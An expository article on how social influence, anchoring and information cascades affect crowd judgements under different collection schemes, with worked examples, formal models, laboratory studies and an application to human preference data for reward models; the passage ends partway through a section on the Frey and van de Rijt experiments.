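# Social influence and anchoring when human judgements are collected in sequence or at the same time

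## Four ways to collect judgements and what can bias them

When one person's judgement is unreliable, people often ask several others and combine the answers. Shopping sites average star ratings, journals gather referee reports, and AI companies pay people to compare the outputs of their models. The combined answer tends to be more accurate than a typical individual answer because people err in different directions and part of the error cancels. Less of the error may cancel when people know one another's answers. Social influence is any change in a person's answer that comes from knowing what others answered. Psychologists have studied it since at least the 1930s.

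A publisher wants to know how many errors a machine-translated manual contains. The true number is 100, but nobody has counted. Four reviewers skim the manual, and the publisher can collect their estimates in four ways. In blind collection, each reviewer answers without seeing the others' answers. In a visible sequence, the reviewers answer one after another, and each sees some or all of the earlier answers before answering. In revision rounds, everyone first answers blind, then sees the other answers and may change their own, once or several times. In live discussion, the reviewers exchange reasons or signals in real time, in one group or across small linked groups.

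The psychologist Solomon Asch used a visible sequence in his experiments of the 1950s, in which a single participant had to announce a judgement just after a group of peers had stated a wrong one. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer, 2012) describes an experiment with revision rounds at ETH Zürich. Groups of twelve students answered the same factual question five times. Depending on the condition, between rounds they saw nothing, the average of the others' answers, or every answer so far.

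What a person has seen before answering matters much more than when they answer, so "sequential" and "simultaneous" are poor names for these differences. A reviewer who answers four days after a colleague still answers blind if the colleague's figure stayed hidden. Four reviewers in the same room do not answer blind if they can see a running average on a shared screen. Estimize, a website that collects forecasts of company earnings from users who post at different times, switched to blind forecasting in November 2015 (Da and Huang, 2019, *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*). The first person in a visible sequence also answers blind, but theirs is the only blind answer recorded, and nobody can reconstruct the others afterwards. Revision rounds keep a blind answer from everyone.

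### Where the pull comes from

A reviewer who was going to write 110 sees that a colleague wrote 60, and writes 85 instead. This could happen for at least three reasons.

The reviewer may take the 60 as evidence, since the colleague read the same manual, perhaps more carefully. Or the reviewer may not want to stand out. Deutsch and Gerard drew this distinction in 1955, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. They defined informational influence as influence to accept what another person supplies "as evidence about reality", and normative influence as influence to conform with the positive expectations of others or of oneself. People can yield to normative influence without believing the judgement they go along with.

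To separate the two, they adapted Asch's task and ran it with 101 students at New York University. Each student did the easy job of matching a line with one of three others, while the experimenters' confederates unanimously gave wrong answers on 12 of every 18 trials. Students who sat face to face with the confederates averaged 7.08 errors in the confederates' direction over two series of 18 trials. Other students, who sat behind partitions, answered by pressing buttons and saw lights that supposedly showed the others' answers, averaged 5.92. When the experimenters kept this second setup but promised theatre tickets to the five groups with the fewest errors, the average rose to 12.47.

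Errors doubled when tickets were offered, even though the tickets rewarded accuracy and the lights gave the same evidence with or without them. Seven of the fifteen students in the rewarded groups mentioned, without prompting, a sense of obligation to the other members; none in the unrewarded version did. It is hard to explain the increase by anything but a wish to agree, though the comparison rests on 15 students against 13. The 5.92 errors behind partitions are harder to interpret. Many of those students had not grasped that their answers were anonymous, so the errors probably reflect some normative pressure as well as informational influence.

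Deutsch and Gerard also had students write down their own judgement before seeing the others'. Behind the partitions, this reduced errors from 5.92 to 1.37. Errors fell only to 3.90 when the students wrote on an erasable pad and knew that nobody else would read it. So writing down an answer first protects people against the group's influence, especially when others might see that answer.

The third reason does not require other people. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, observed that people often estimate by starting from an initial value and adjusting it, and that they usually adjust too little, so "different starting points yield different estimates, which are biased toward the initial values". They named this anchoring. In their best-known demonstration, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants first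 judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

The number on a wheel of fortune carries no information about the United Nations, and nobody would agree with it out of politeness, so the experiment isolates anchoring well. But it makes people attend to the number by first asking whether the true answer is higher or lower, and a colleague's estimate in the corner of a screen may get less attention. People can also produce their own anchors. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from one to eight, which is 40,320. The median estimate was 512 among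 those who saw the numbers in ascending order and 2,250 among those who saw them in descending order, presumably because each group extrapolated from its first few multiplications. Blind collection therefore removes only the anchors that come from other people's answers.

Herding means that later answers move towards earlier ones, for whatever reason. It can be sensible. Da and Huang point out that followers may improve the result if someone with very precise information speaks early. In the extreme case, an information cascade, each person rationally follows the earlier answers and ignores their own evidence. One usually cannot tell from converging answers alone which mechanism was at work, and this matters because the remedies differ. Anonymity weakens the wish to agree but should do little against anchoring, because people still see the earlier number.

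### Individual and collective accuracy

Whether social influence does harm depends on whether one measures individual or collective accuracy. Individual accuracy is how often single people are right, or how close they come. Collective accuracy is the same measure applied to their combined answer, which may be a mean, a median or a majority. The two can move in opposite directions, and for the mean this can be explained exactly.

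Write $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the individual answers, $m$ for their mean and $T$ for the truth. Then

$$(m-T)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-T)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-m)^2 .$$

The left side is the squared error of the mean. The first term on the right is the average squared error of the individuals, and the second is diversity, the average squared distance of the answers from their own mean. The equation follows from writing each error $x_i - T$ as $(x_i - m) + (m - T)$, squaring it and averaging. The cross term vanishes because deviations from a mean sum to zero. The social scientist Scott Page calls the result the diversity prediction theorem and writes it as "Crowd Error = Average Error - Diversity".

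This identity is arithmetic, so it holds for any set of numbers. The mean therefore gets worse exactly when diversity falls by more than average individual error does. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) explains that the more diverse of two groups has the better mean only if their average individual errors are equal, and that adding diversity often raises individual error as well. The identity therefore does not prove, as people sometimes think, that more diverse groups are more accurate. The same page shows that the identity also holds for a family of other distance measures (the Bregman divergences), provided that the combined answer is still the mean. There is no equally simple identity for a median or a majority vote.

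The choice of average can also matter a great deal. In the Zürich experiment, most estimates were low and a few were enormous. According to Mavrodiev and colleagues, the ordinary mean was closer to the truth than individuals' first estimates in only 21.3% of cases. Averaging the logarithms instead raised that to 77.1%.

A second formula, also on Page's slides, explains why a larger crowd does not rescue a herd. Before anyone has answered, the expected squared error of the mean is

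$$B^2 + \frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{Var} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\mathrm{Cov},$$

where $B$ is the average bias, Var the average variance of the individual answers and Cov the average covariance between pairs of them. The variance term shrinks as people join. The covariance term does not. Suppose there is no bias and the variance is 1,000. A hundred independent people have an expected squared error of 10. If seeing one another's answers produces an average covariance of 200, the figure is 208, and no number of extra people will bring it below 200.

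### The four reviewers, worked through

Suppose the reviewers privately estimate 60, 90, 110 and 160 errors. If they report these estimates without seeing each other's, the average is 105, which is close to the true number, while the individual estimates are on average much further off.

Now suppose the publisher uses a visible sequence, and each later reviewer reports the midpoint between their own opinion and the mean of the answers so far. The reviewer whose private opinion is 60 goes first and reports 60. The next has a private opinion of 90, sees 60, and reports 75. The third holds 110, sees a mean of 67.5, and reports 88.75. The last holds 160, sees a mean of about 74.6, and reports about 117.3. The final mean is about 85. It would be about 128 if the reviewers answered in the opposite order.

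| Collection | Answers given | Mean | Squared error of the mean | Average individual squared error | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 60, 90, 110, 160 | 105 | 25 | 1,350 | 1,325 |
| Visible sequence, 60 first | 60, 75, 88.8, 117.3 | 85.3 | 217 | 663 | 445 |
| Visible sequence, 160 first | 160, 135, 118.8, 99.0 | 128.2 | 794 | 1,294 | 500 |
| One revision round, halfway to the mean | 82.5, 97.5, 107.5, 132.5 | 105 | 25 | 356 | 331 |

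When 60 is the first answer, average individual error halves. Every reviewer who sees an earlier answer can defend using it, and the last reviewer's error falls from 60 to about 17. But diversity falls by about 880 while individual error falls by only about 687, so the error of the mean rises by roughly 192. When 160 is the first answer, individual error barely falls and the group does far worse.

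The damage comes from unequal weights. When reviewers answer blind, each private opinion counts for 25% of the mean. Under the midpoint rule, the first reviewer's opinion counts for 54.7%, the second's for 18.2%, the third's for 14.6% and the last one's for 12.5%, because the first opinion reappears inside every later answer. The result then depends on who goes first. Averaged over all 24 possible orders, the squared error of the mean is about 236. Some orders give a mean closer to the truth than the blind mean, such as 90, 160, 110, 60, which gives about 102, but a publisher who does not know the truth cannot pick that order.

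The last row of the table shows why revision rounds need separate treatment. If all four reviewers answer blind, see the mean of 105 and move halfway towards it, individual error falls by almost three quarters but the mean stays the same. The mean shifts only if some reviewers move further than others, and whether the shift improves it depends on who moves further. Mavrodiev and colleagues argue that whether social influence helps or harms a crowd is an "ill-defined" question until we know how diverse and how accurate the opinions were at the start.

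The midpoint rule assumes more influence than studies of advice find on average. These studies measure how far people move from their own first estimate towards an adviser's, as a share of the gap. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pools 129 datasets with 17,296 people, reports a shift of 32% for advisers who seem poor, 37% for neutral ones and 48% for those who seem good. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) cites an overall average of 39%, compared with 20% to 30% in an earlier review. With 39% in place of the midpoint, the sequence that starts from 60 ends at a mean of 90, with a squared error of 99 and an average individual squared error of 720, so the pattern is the same but weaker. Unlike the people in the advice studies, reviewers in a visible sequence have not settled on their own estimate before seeing other people's, and going by Deutsch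 and Gerard's results with written answers, they may well give way more easily.

### From human feedback to a reward model

In AI development, human feedback means ratings, comparisons, labels or comments from people that developers use to train or evaluate a system. In the usual training method, which Nathan Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an annotator reads a prompt with two candidate answers and marks the better one. Developers then train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score $r$, so that the scores match the recorded choices. Under the standard Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$. The developers then train another model to produce answers that score highly. Comparisons can also be used for evaluation. Arena, a public site where visitors vote between the answers of two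 unnamed models, ranks the models by fitting the same kind of formula to the votes. It counts only votes cast before the names appear, which hides who made the models but doesn't address whether voters can see other people's votes. In both uses, whatever influences the annotators' choices also affects the scores. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, lists their psychology, the interface and the framing of the comparison among these influences. Herding, in which annotators follow earlier ones, would affect the scores in the same way. If 60% of annotators privately prefer answer A, the fitted gap between the scores is about 0.41. If later annotators follow earlier ones until the split is 75 to 25, the gap is about 1.10, and the recorded votes don't show that herding caused the increase.

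Many such comparisons have no correct answer like the 100 errors in the manual. Developers use preferences largely for questions without a right answer, such as which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder. Collective accuracy then has to mean closeness to something else, most naturally the split of opinion that the same people would have produced if they had judged blind.

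## What mathematical models predict for sequential and simultaneous answers

The four reviewers moved towards earlier answers because the example assumed a midpoint rule. In the early 1990s, economists asked whether people who reason perfectly and care only about being right would also lead one another astray. Abhijit Banerjee published a model in 1992 in which they do. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) presents another, which is easier to follow because people choose between only two options.

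### How an information cascade starts

Suppose raters must say which of two translations, A or B, is more faithful. A is better, but before reading them the raters consider both equally likely to be. Each rater reads both and forms a private opinion, which is right 70% of the time and independent of everyone else's. The raters answer one at a time, and each sees all earlier answers but not the reasons behind them. A rater who finds the evidence evenly balanced goes with their own opinion.

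The first rater reports their opinion, and the second can infer that opinion from the answer. The second rater also reports their own opinion, even if they disagree with the first, because the evidence is then balanced and they go with their own view. So the first two answers both reveal what the raters privately thought.

Now suppose both said B, and the third rater privately favours A. That makes two opinions for B and one for A, all equally reliable. By Bayes' rule the odds in favour of B are

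$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^2 \times \frac{0.3}{0.7} = \frac{7}{3},$$

a 70% chance that B is better. The third rater therefore answers B, as they would have done if they had privately favoured B. Their answer reveals nothing about their opinion, which leaves the fourth rater in exactly the third rater's position, and everyone after that too. Once one side leads by two votes, a cascade has begun and no further private opinion gets out.

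If the first two raters disagree, their answers cancel and the third rater is in the position of the first. Each fresh pair is right together with probability 0.49, wrong together with probability 0.09, and split with probability 0.42. A split only restarts the process, so

$$P(\text{wrong cascade}) = \frac{0.09}{0.09+0.49} = \frac{0.09}{0.58} \approx 15.5\%.$$

A cascade starts after about three and a half raters on average, and only 1.3% of sequences are still free of one after ten raters. If 21 raters answered without seeing each other's answers, their majority would be wrong 2.6% of the time. A sequence of 21 raters who can see earlier answers is wrong about six times as often, and a sequence of 2,100 would do no better. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024), a review of three decades of this theory, describes the result as a complete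 blockage of learning.

Individual raters still gain from seeing earlier answers. The first two are right 70% of the time, the third 78.4%, and those far down the line about 84.5%. Following earlier answers is a reasonable choice for each rater, but it makes the group's majority less likely to be right than if everyone had answered independently.

The 15.5% chance of a wrong cascade depends on how people handle ties. In the 1992 model, a person with balanced evidence flips a coin, which raises the chance to 24.7% because a two-vote lead may come from one opinion and one coin flip.

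### What weakens the result

However long a cascade runs, it holds only two votes' worth of evidence, or odds of about 5.4 to 1. A rater whose private opinion is right more than 84.5% of the time should therefore trust that opinion over any number of followers. If later raters know how accurate this person is, they gain new evidence from the dissenting answer. Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that it may be better for the least accurate people to go first. The opposite order can be harmful because, if the first person is even slightly more accurate than the rest, the second defers at once and the whole cascade rests on a single opinion.

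Occasional public evidence also makes a correct cascade more likely. Bikhchandani and colleagues model private opinions that are right 75% of the time and pieces of public evidence that are equally reliable. By the 1,000th person, 81% of sequences are in the correct cascade if no public evidence appears, 86% if it appears once per 1,000 people on average, and 98% if it appears ten times per 1,000 on average.

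Showing raters each other's reasons also helps, because the problem arises when people see answers without the opinions behind them. If a rater could write "B, though on my own reading I preferred A", later raters could use that reading as evidence, and enough such remarks would eventually change the group's answer. Finer scales can have a similar effect, since a rating out of 100 can show a slight preference that a vote between A and B hides. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a result by Lee that behaviour generally converges on the correct action when people can choose from a continuum of actions.

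A collector can also hide the early answers for a while. If the first ten raters answer blind and everyone after them sees those ten answers, the chance of a wrong cascade falls from 15.5% to about 6.3%. The first ten can't learn from other raters, but each adds their own opinion to what later raters see.

Finally, real followers are less consistent than Bayes' rule requires. Hisakado and Mori (2018), in *Digital herders and phase transition in a voting model*, mix two kinds of voters. Independent voters choose the correct option with probability $q$, while followers always choose whichever option is ahead. Suppose followers make up a share $h$ of the voters and the wrong option leads. Correct votes now come only from the independents, at a rate of $(1-h)q$. If that rate exceeds one half, the wrong lead shrinks and eventually disappears. A wrong majority can therefore last only if

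$$h > 1-\frac{1}{2q}.$$

For $q = 0.7$ the threshold is about 29%. Below it, a long enough sequence ends with a correct majority, and the followers are right more often than the independents. Followers who copy in proportion to the votes, choosing an option with 60% of the votes 60% of the time, delay the correct majority but never create a lasting wrong one. Followers who see no more than the last two votes don't create a lasting wrong majority either.

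People seem to fall between these types. In a companion paper, *Two kinds of Phase transitions in a Voting model*, Hisakado and Mori (2018) use a smooth curve fitted to their own experiments. On that curve, a follower who sees a 60–40 split chooses the leading option about 68% of the time, and one who sees 70–30 does so about 82% of the time. With this curve and $q = 0.7$, their equations put the threshold at about 76% followers instead of 29%. Whether errors last therefore depends heavily on how strongly people react to a small lead, which has to be measured. These thresholds apply to endless sequences. With five raters per item, later answers have little chance to outweigh an early error, even if there are few followers.

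### One equation for visible sequences and revision rounds

Yang and Grenier, in *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices*, try to explain with a single equation why experiments on social influence disagree. They give the probability that a person picks the correct one of two options as

$$P = (1-w)\,I + w\,S(x), \qquad S(x)=\frac{x^2}{x^2+(1-x)^2}.$$

Here $I$ is the probability of being right alone, $x$ is the share of visible answers that are correct, and $w$ is the weight the person puts on those answers. The function $S$ exaggerates majorities. If 60% of the visible answers are correct, someone who relied on them entirely would be right 69% of the time, and if 80% are correct, 94% of the time. Yang and Grenier chose the exponent of 2 and kept it throughout. With this exponent, their curve is close to the one that Hisakado and Mori fitted.

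In revision rounds everyone has the same $w$. In a visible sequence the weight grows with the number of earlier answers, $i$:

$$w_i=\frac{a\,i}{1+a\,i}.$$

The first person has nobody to follow, so $w_0 = 0$. If $a$ is one third, the fourth person gives equal weight to their own judgement and to the three earlier answers.

The share of correct answers, $x$, stops changing between revision rounds when $x = (1-w)I + wS(x)$. If 60% of people would answer a question correctly alone ($I = 0.6$) and $w = 0.5$, the condition becomes $x = 0.3 + 0.5\,S(x)$. It holds at $x = 0.75$, where $S(x) = 0.9$, because $0.3 + 0.45 = 0.75$. This is the only solution, so a large group ends up 75% correct whatever its initial share of correct answers.

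With $w = 0.8$ the condition has three solutions, at about 14%, 47% and 91%. Only the first and last are stable. A group slightly above 47% drifts up to 91% correct, and a group slightly below 47% drifts down to 14%. For this question, the change from one stable outcome to two, called a bifurcation, happens when $w$ reaches about two thirds.

The same arithmetic shows whether a group recovers from a bad start. Suppose 30% of people would choose the inferior option alone, but by accident it has 60% of the answers so far. With $w = 0.5$, about 50% of people will choose it next, so its popularity falls. With $w = 0.8$, about 61% will, so the error persists. Yang and Grenier cite van de Rijt's 2022 reanalysis of several experiments on conformity, crowdfunding and product reviews, which found that groups recovered in all of them. They also note that in other markets and experiments the early error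 does persist.

Yang and Grenier simulated groups of 21 to find out when influence helps. They varied $I$ and the strength of influence over a grid of values, with 75 revisions in the revision rounds, and compared the majority's accuracy with that of a blind majority.

| | Visible sequence | Revision rounds, moderate influence | Revision rounds, very strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people would be right alone | Harms | Helps | Harms |
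| Most people would be wrong alone | Helps | Harms | Helps |

The protocols differ because the first few answers in a visible sequence strongly influence the later ones. With $I = 0.6$ and $a = 0.33$, the second person is right 70% of the time if the first was right and 45% if the first was wrong. In revision rounds, by contrast, a large part of the group has to start out wrong before the rest follow.

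Yang and Grenier use three groups of three to illustrate how answering in sequence can do harm on easy questions. When people answer without seeing each other's answers, two members of each group are correct, so six of the nine people and all three majorities are right. When they answer in turn and can see earlier answers, two groups become unanimously correct. In the third, the mistaken member speaks first and one other member adopts the wrong answer. Seven of the nine people are then right, but only two of the three majorities are. Yang and Grenier compare this to gerrymandering, because the extra correct answers occur in groups that already had a correct majority.

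On questions that most people would get wrong alone, the example's results reverse. Nearly all the blind majorities are already wrong, so influence can do little harm to them, and sometimes a correct minority member speaks first and the group follows. The average person still does worse. Whoever collects the answers rarely knows in advance which questions will mislead most people, so this result is not a reason to prefer a visible sequence for hard questions. Yang and Grenier make a similar point about the search for a single best way to structure a group.

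The table accounts for one apparent contradiction. Frey and van de Rijt used visible sequences and found that influence lowered collective accuracy on easy questions, while Becker and colleagues used revision rounds and found that it raised the accuracy of groups that started out mostly right.

### How well the equation fits earlier data

Yang and Grenier also looked for the two outcomes in four earlier datasets: a laboratory and an online experiment by Frey and van de Rijt, an experiment by Mori and colleagues, and one by Becker and colleagues. They kept the questions that 40% to 60% of people answered correctly alone, and tested whether the distribution of the share of correct answers per group had one peak or two. In the three datasets where people answered in sequence, two peaks fitted better when people could see earlier answers, and one peak fitted better when they could not. In Becker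 and colleagues' experiment, where people revised their answers in rounds, one peak fitted better in both conditions. Yang and Grenier attribute this to the experiment having only two rounds of revision. Their simulation shows one peak after two rounds and two peaks after a hundred.

The evidence for two stable outcomes is weaker than it looks because it pools questions that 40% of people get right with questions that 60% get right. With $w = 0.5$ in revision rounds, where each question has only one stable outcome, the first kind settles at 25% correct and the second at 75%, so pooling them produces two peaks. Pooling could do the same in a visible sequence, so a better test would run many groups on the same question. Yang and Grenier also used different strengths of influence for different experiments, with $a = 0.33$ for visible sequences in person, $a = 0.08$ for those online, and $w =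 0.75$ for the revision rounds. Their simulations therefore show that the equation can reproduce the patterns, but not that it can predict them.

Yang and Grenier assume that people's independent judgements stay stable, but the equation only keeps their average stable. In every round each person has the same 60% chance of leaning towards the correct option, whatever they answered before, so each round has a new set of private judgements. Real people tend to remember what they thought. If only nine members of a group of 21 privately favoured the correct option and everyone kept their view, $I$ would stay at 9/21. With $w = 0.5$, the group would then settle at about 28% correct, so moderate influence would entrench the wrong majority. The predicted benefit of revision rounds probably depends on people reconsidering the question between rounds.

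Yang and Grenier suggest extending the equation to questions without a right answer by letting $I$ stand for the share of people who would prefer an option when judging alone. A good procedure preserves the majority's private preference. That standard is too lax for a reward model, because the size of the majority matters too. With $I = 0.6$ and $w = 0.5$, revision rounds turn a 60–40 split into 75–25. As in the earlier example of herding, this widens the fitted gap between the scores to 1.10 without changing which option the majority prefers. With $w = 0.8$, the gap becomes about 2.35 or about −1.81, depending on which side of the dividing line the group started on. So revision rounds that improve a factual majority can still distort a reward model if developers train it on the final answers instead of the first ones.

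### When the order of voting makes no difference

Everyone in a cascade wants their own answer to be right, but voters on a committee may care only about the committee's decision, which changes how they should vote. Dekel and Piccione (2000), in *Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections*, prove that in that case, voting in sequence with earlier votes visible can work exactly like voting without seeing anyone else's vote.

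Suppose 21 raters choose between translations A and B by majority vote, and all of them want the better one to win. The first five vote B. The sixth privately favours A but, on the evidence so far, should think B is probably better. However, the sixth vote changes the result only if the other twenty split ten to ten. If everyone else votes their private opinion, those twenty opinions then cancel out, leaving the sixth rater's own opinion to decide, so the best vote is A. Every other rater can reason in the same way. The 21 votes are then the same as blind votes, and the majority is wrong 2.6% of the time instead of 15.5%.

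The general theorem covers any voting order, including orders in which several people vote at once. It concerns strategies that everyone shares and that use private information. If such a strategy is an equilibrium when all vote at the same time, it is also an equilibrium in every sequence, and the reverse holds too. In an equilibrium, nobody gains by being the only one to change strategy. Later voters know more than earlier ones, but the extra knowledge doesn't help them, because they already vote as though the others were split so that their own vote decides the outcome.

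The theorem does not rule out herding. Dekel and Piccione cite work by Fey and by Wit, who found a second equilibrium in a simple version of the game, in which people vote their private opinions until one option leads by two, and then everyone votes for the leader. So the theorem shows only that strategic voters can ignore the order. For unanimous decisions, where an option passes only if everybody votes for it, Dekel and Piccione prove the stronger result that essentially all the equilibria are the same in every order, even if the voters differ in how well informed they are.

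Paid raters fit these assumptions poorly. The theorem requires two options, which raters have when they compare two answers but not when they use a five-point scale. With more than two options, a vote can be decisive in more than one way. The main theorem also requires voters to have equally good information. If some raters are known to be more careful than others, it matters who voted for what, and the equivalence can fail.

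Incentives are a bigger problem, because the argument works only for people who care about the group's decision and not about their own answer. A rater paid for being individually correct is in the same position as someone in a cascade, and one paid for agreeing with colleagues has a reason to copy them even against the evidence. A shared reward might not help either, since Deutsch and Gerard's students made twice as many errors when their group could win theatre tickets for accuracy. Most raters would also have to follow unfamiliar reasoning about a tie they will probably never see, without knowing how many people come after them.

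The argument depends on each voter reasoning from the case where their vote is decisive. Even perfectly strategic raters could not do this if their answers went into a reward model, because developers who fit scores to all the recorded choices do not apply a majority threshold, so every vote shifts the scores a little. The theorem is therefore a poor reason to show raters earlier answers.

### Anchored sequential deliberation

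Some groups revise a shared text in turn instead of voting. Tu and Goel (2026), in *Anchored Sequential Deliberation*, model a process in which each round shows the current draft to a randomly chosen pair of people and asks them to agree on a new one. The two people in a pair discuss the draft live, and the pairs work in sequence. Each person in the model has an ideal outcome between 0 and 1, with no true answer, and this outcome might be how strict a labelling guideline should be.

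Let $O_{t-1}$ be the current draft, and let $U$ and $V$ be the ideals of the next pair. Before they negotiate, both move part of the way towards the draft:

$$\tilde U=(1-\lambda)U+\lambda O_{t-1},\qquad \tilde V=(1-\lambda)V+\lambda O_{t-1}.$$

The anchoring strength $\lambda$ runs from 0, for no anchoring, up to but not including 1. The two then bargain, knowing that the draft stands if they fail to agree. Tu and Goel assume Nash bargaining, which picks the outcome that maximises the product of the two people's gains. On a line, that outcome is the median of the two shifted positions and the draft, which gives

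$$O_t=(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{Median}(U,V,O_{t-1})+\lambda O_{t-1}.$$

If the draft is at 0.2, the pair's ideals are 0.5 and 0.9, and $\lambda$ is 0.5, they argue for 0.35 and 0.55 and agree on 0.35. Without anchoring, they would have agreed on 0.5. If their ideals lie on opposite sides of the draft, they leave the draft unchanged.

Anchoring makes the influence of a group's first draft fade more slowly. Tu and Goel compare two runs that have the same pairs but different first drafts. On average, the gap between the runs shrinks each round to at most $(1+\lambda)/2$ of its previous size, and it never falls below $\lambda$ times that size. Without anchoring ($\lambda = 0$), the expected gap at least halves every round. With $\lambda = 0.8$, between 11% and 35% of the expected gap remains after ten rounds.

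Their main result on quality, however, is that stronger anchoring never makes the expected distortion worse once the process has run long enough for the first draft not to matter. Distortion is an outcome's average distance from people's ideals, divided by the smallest average distance that any outcome could achieve, so the best possible value is 1. The result holds for any distribution of ideals. With stronger anchoring, each pair moves the draft less, so the outcome reflects many pairs instead of mostly the last few. If ideals are spread evenly between 0 and 1, long-run distortion is about 1.14 without anchoring and between 1.014 and 1.019 with $\lambda = 0.8$.

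The improvement can appear within a few rounds. For evenly spread ideals and a first draft that matches a random person's ideal, Tu and Goel's equations give a distortion of 1.20 after one round without anchoring and 1.26 with $\lambda = 0.8$. By the fifth round, the anchored process has a distortion of 1.13 or below, which is lower than the unanchored process reaches in the long run. The effect of an extreme first draft would take longer to fade.

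The first draft's influence fades as long as new people keep arriving, because each pair replaces the previous draft. With the four reviewers, the first answer counted for more than half of the final mean because the publisher averaged every answer. If the process stops after two or three pairs, anchoring still slows the move away from the first draft but does little to make the result more stable.

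Anchoring does not help every population. If about 71% of people want 0 and the rest want 1, long-run distortion is about 1.21 at every anchoring strength. As anchoring grows, the outcome concentrates around a point where the expected movement is zero. If ideals are symmetric, that point is the population median and therefore the best outcome, but if they are skewed, it may not be. Tu and Goel also assume that everyone has the same $\lambda$, that the pull is proportional to distance, and that the decision lies on a single line. They tested the process in simulations, not with people. Because they judge outcomes by people's ideals, their result does not show that the process would correct an error most participants share.

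## Laboratory experiments in which people see earlier answers before giving their own

Information cascades are hard to recognise outside the laboratory because nobody knows what the followers privately thought. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt avoided this problem by giving participants their private evidence. Participants guessed which of two urns the experimenters had picked. Two thirds of the balls in one urn were of one kind, and two thirds of those in the other were of another kind. Each participant in turn saw one ball in private and then announced a guess, earning money if it was correct. The experimenters knew which ball each participant had seen, so they could tell when someone guessed against that evidence.

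This is the translation example from the cascade model, except that private opinions are right 67% of the time instead of 70%. If the first two people guess urn A, a third person whose ball points to B should still guess A, because the odds favour A by two to one. Anderson and Holt found that cascades formed in most of the rounds where the early guesses made it rational to follow them. With evidence this weak, about 20% of cascades should settle on the wrong urn, if people with balanced evidence guess the urn their own ball points to.

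We can't learn much from the experiment about how people reason, because someone who just counts the guesses, adds their own ball and goes with the larger number will nearly always act as Bayes' rule requires. It does show that wanting to be right is enough to start a cascade. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment and added two other sets of rules, one with majority voting and one that rewarded conformity. They modelled the conformity rewards on proceedings in which people have an incentive to make their reports agree, and observed substantial cascades. Annotators who earn a bonus for matching their colleagues have the same incentive.

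### Eight copies of one music market

Matters of taste have no correct answer, so experimenters cannot count wrong cascades, but they can run the same process several times and check whether it produces the same result. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, did this with 48 songs by unknown bands and 14,341 participants, most of them from a website for teenagers. Participants chose songs to hear, rated them and could then download them.

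Salganik and colleagues showed a random 20% of participants only the names of the bands and songs. The other 80% also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. These people were split at random into eight "worlds" of about 700 each, and they saw only the downloads from their own world. Every song started with zero downloads in each world. The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among the participants who saw only names.

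In all eight worlds the popular songs were more popular, and the unpopular ones less popular, than among the blind participants. Which songs succeeded also varied from world to world. Salganik and colleagues measured this variation by averaging the differences in each song's share of downloads between every pair of worlds. Some difference would arise by chance even without social influence, so they also split the blind participants at random 1,000 times into two halves, each the size of a world, and measured the differences between the halves. The worlds differed from one another significantly more than the halves did. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

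Even a "hit" had few downloads. The median participant downloaded nothing, and in the first experiment a world had about 830 downloads, or roughly 17 per song, so a few early downloads could change what all later participants saw. People who saw the counts downloaded about as many songs as people who did not (1.2 each against 1.1 in the first experiment, 1.4 against 1.5 in the second), so the counts mostly affected which songs people downloaded.

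Salganik and colleagues ran a second experiment to make the influence stronger. In the first, each participant saw the songs in a random arrangement. In the second, those in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded songs at the top, and inequality and unpredictability increased. I would not attribute all of this increase to social influence in the strict sense, because people also tend to start at the top of a list however it was ordered. The share of female participants also differed, at 36% in the first experiment and 74% in the second. Salganik and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, but random assignment makes groups comparable only within each experiment.

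The downloads in any one world would have looked like broad agreement about which songs were good. Only comparing it with other worlds shows how much of that agreement depended on who happened to choose first. Someone who collects ratings in a single visible sequence can't make that comparison.

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts later tested whether false popularity could become real. They inverted the songs' true popularity and showed the result to people in a market with 12,207 participants. The false popularity became real over time for most songs, but the inversion did not last across the market as a whole. Muchnik and colleagues ran a similar test with votes on a working website.

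### Blind answers against visible counts

The music experiments can't show whether influence makes a group less accurate. Frey and van de Rijt (2021), in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, used questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. Some questions were about which of two shapes was larger or which of two paintings was a van Gogh, and others were about equations, history or geometry. People answered in turn, either without seeing any earlier answers (the blind condition) or after seeing how often earlier participants had chosen each answer.

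The laboratory experiment had eight sessions and 30 questions. EUI's *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020) gives the group size as 10 to 14 people. Frey and van de Rijt measured a question's difficulty, $d$, as the share of people who answered it wrongly in the blind condition. One caption in their appendix defines $d$ as the share of correct answers, but this must be a slip, since an easy question about whether Michelangelo's David stands in Marseille or Florence has a $d$ below 0.1. Their main analysis covers the 25 questions with $d$ below one half, which most people answered correctly in the blind condition.

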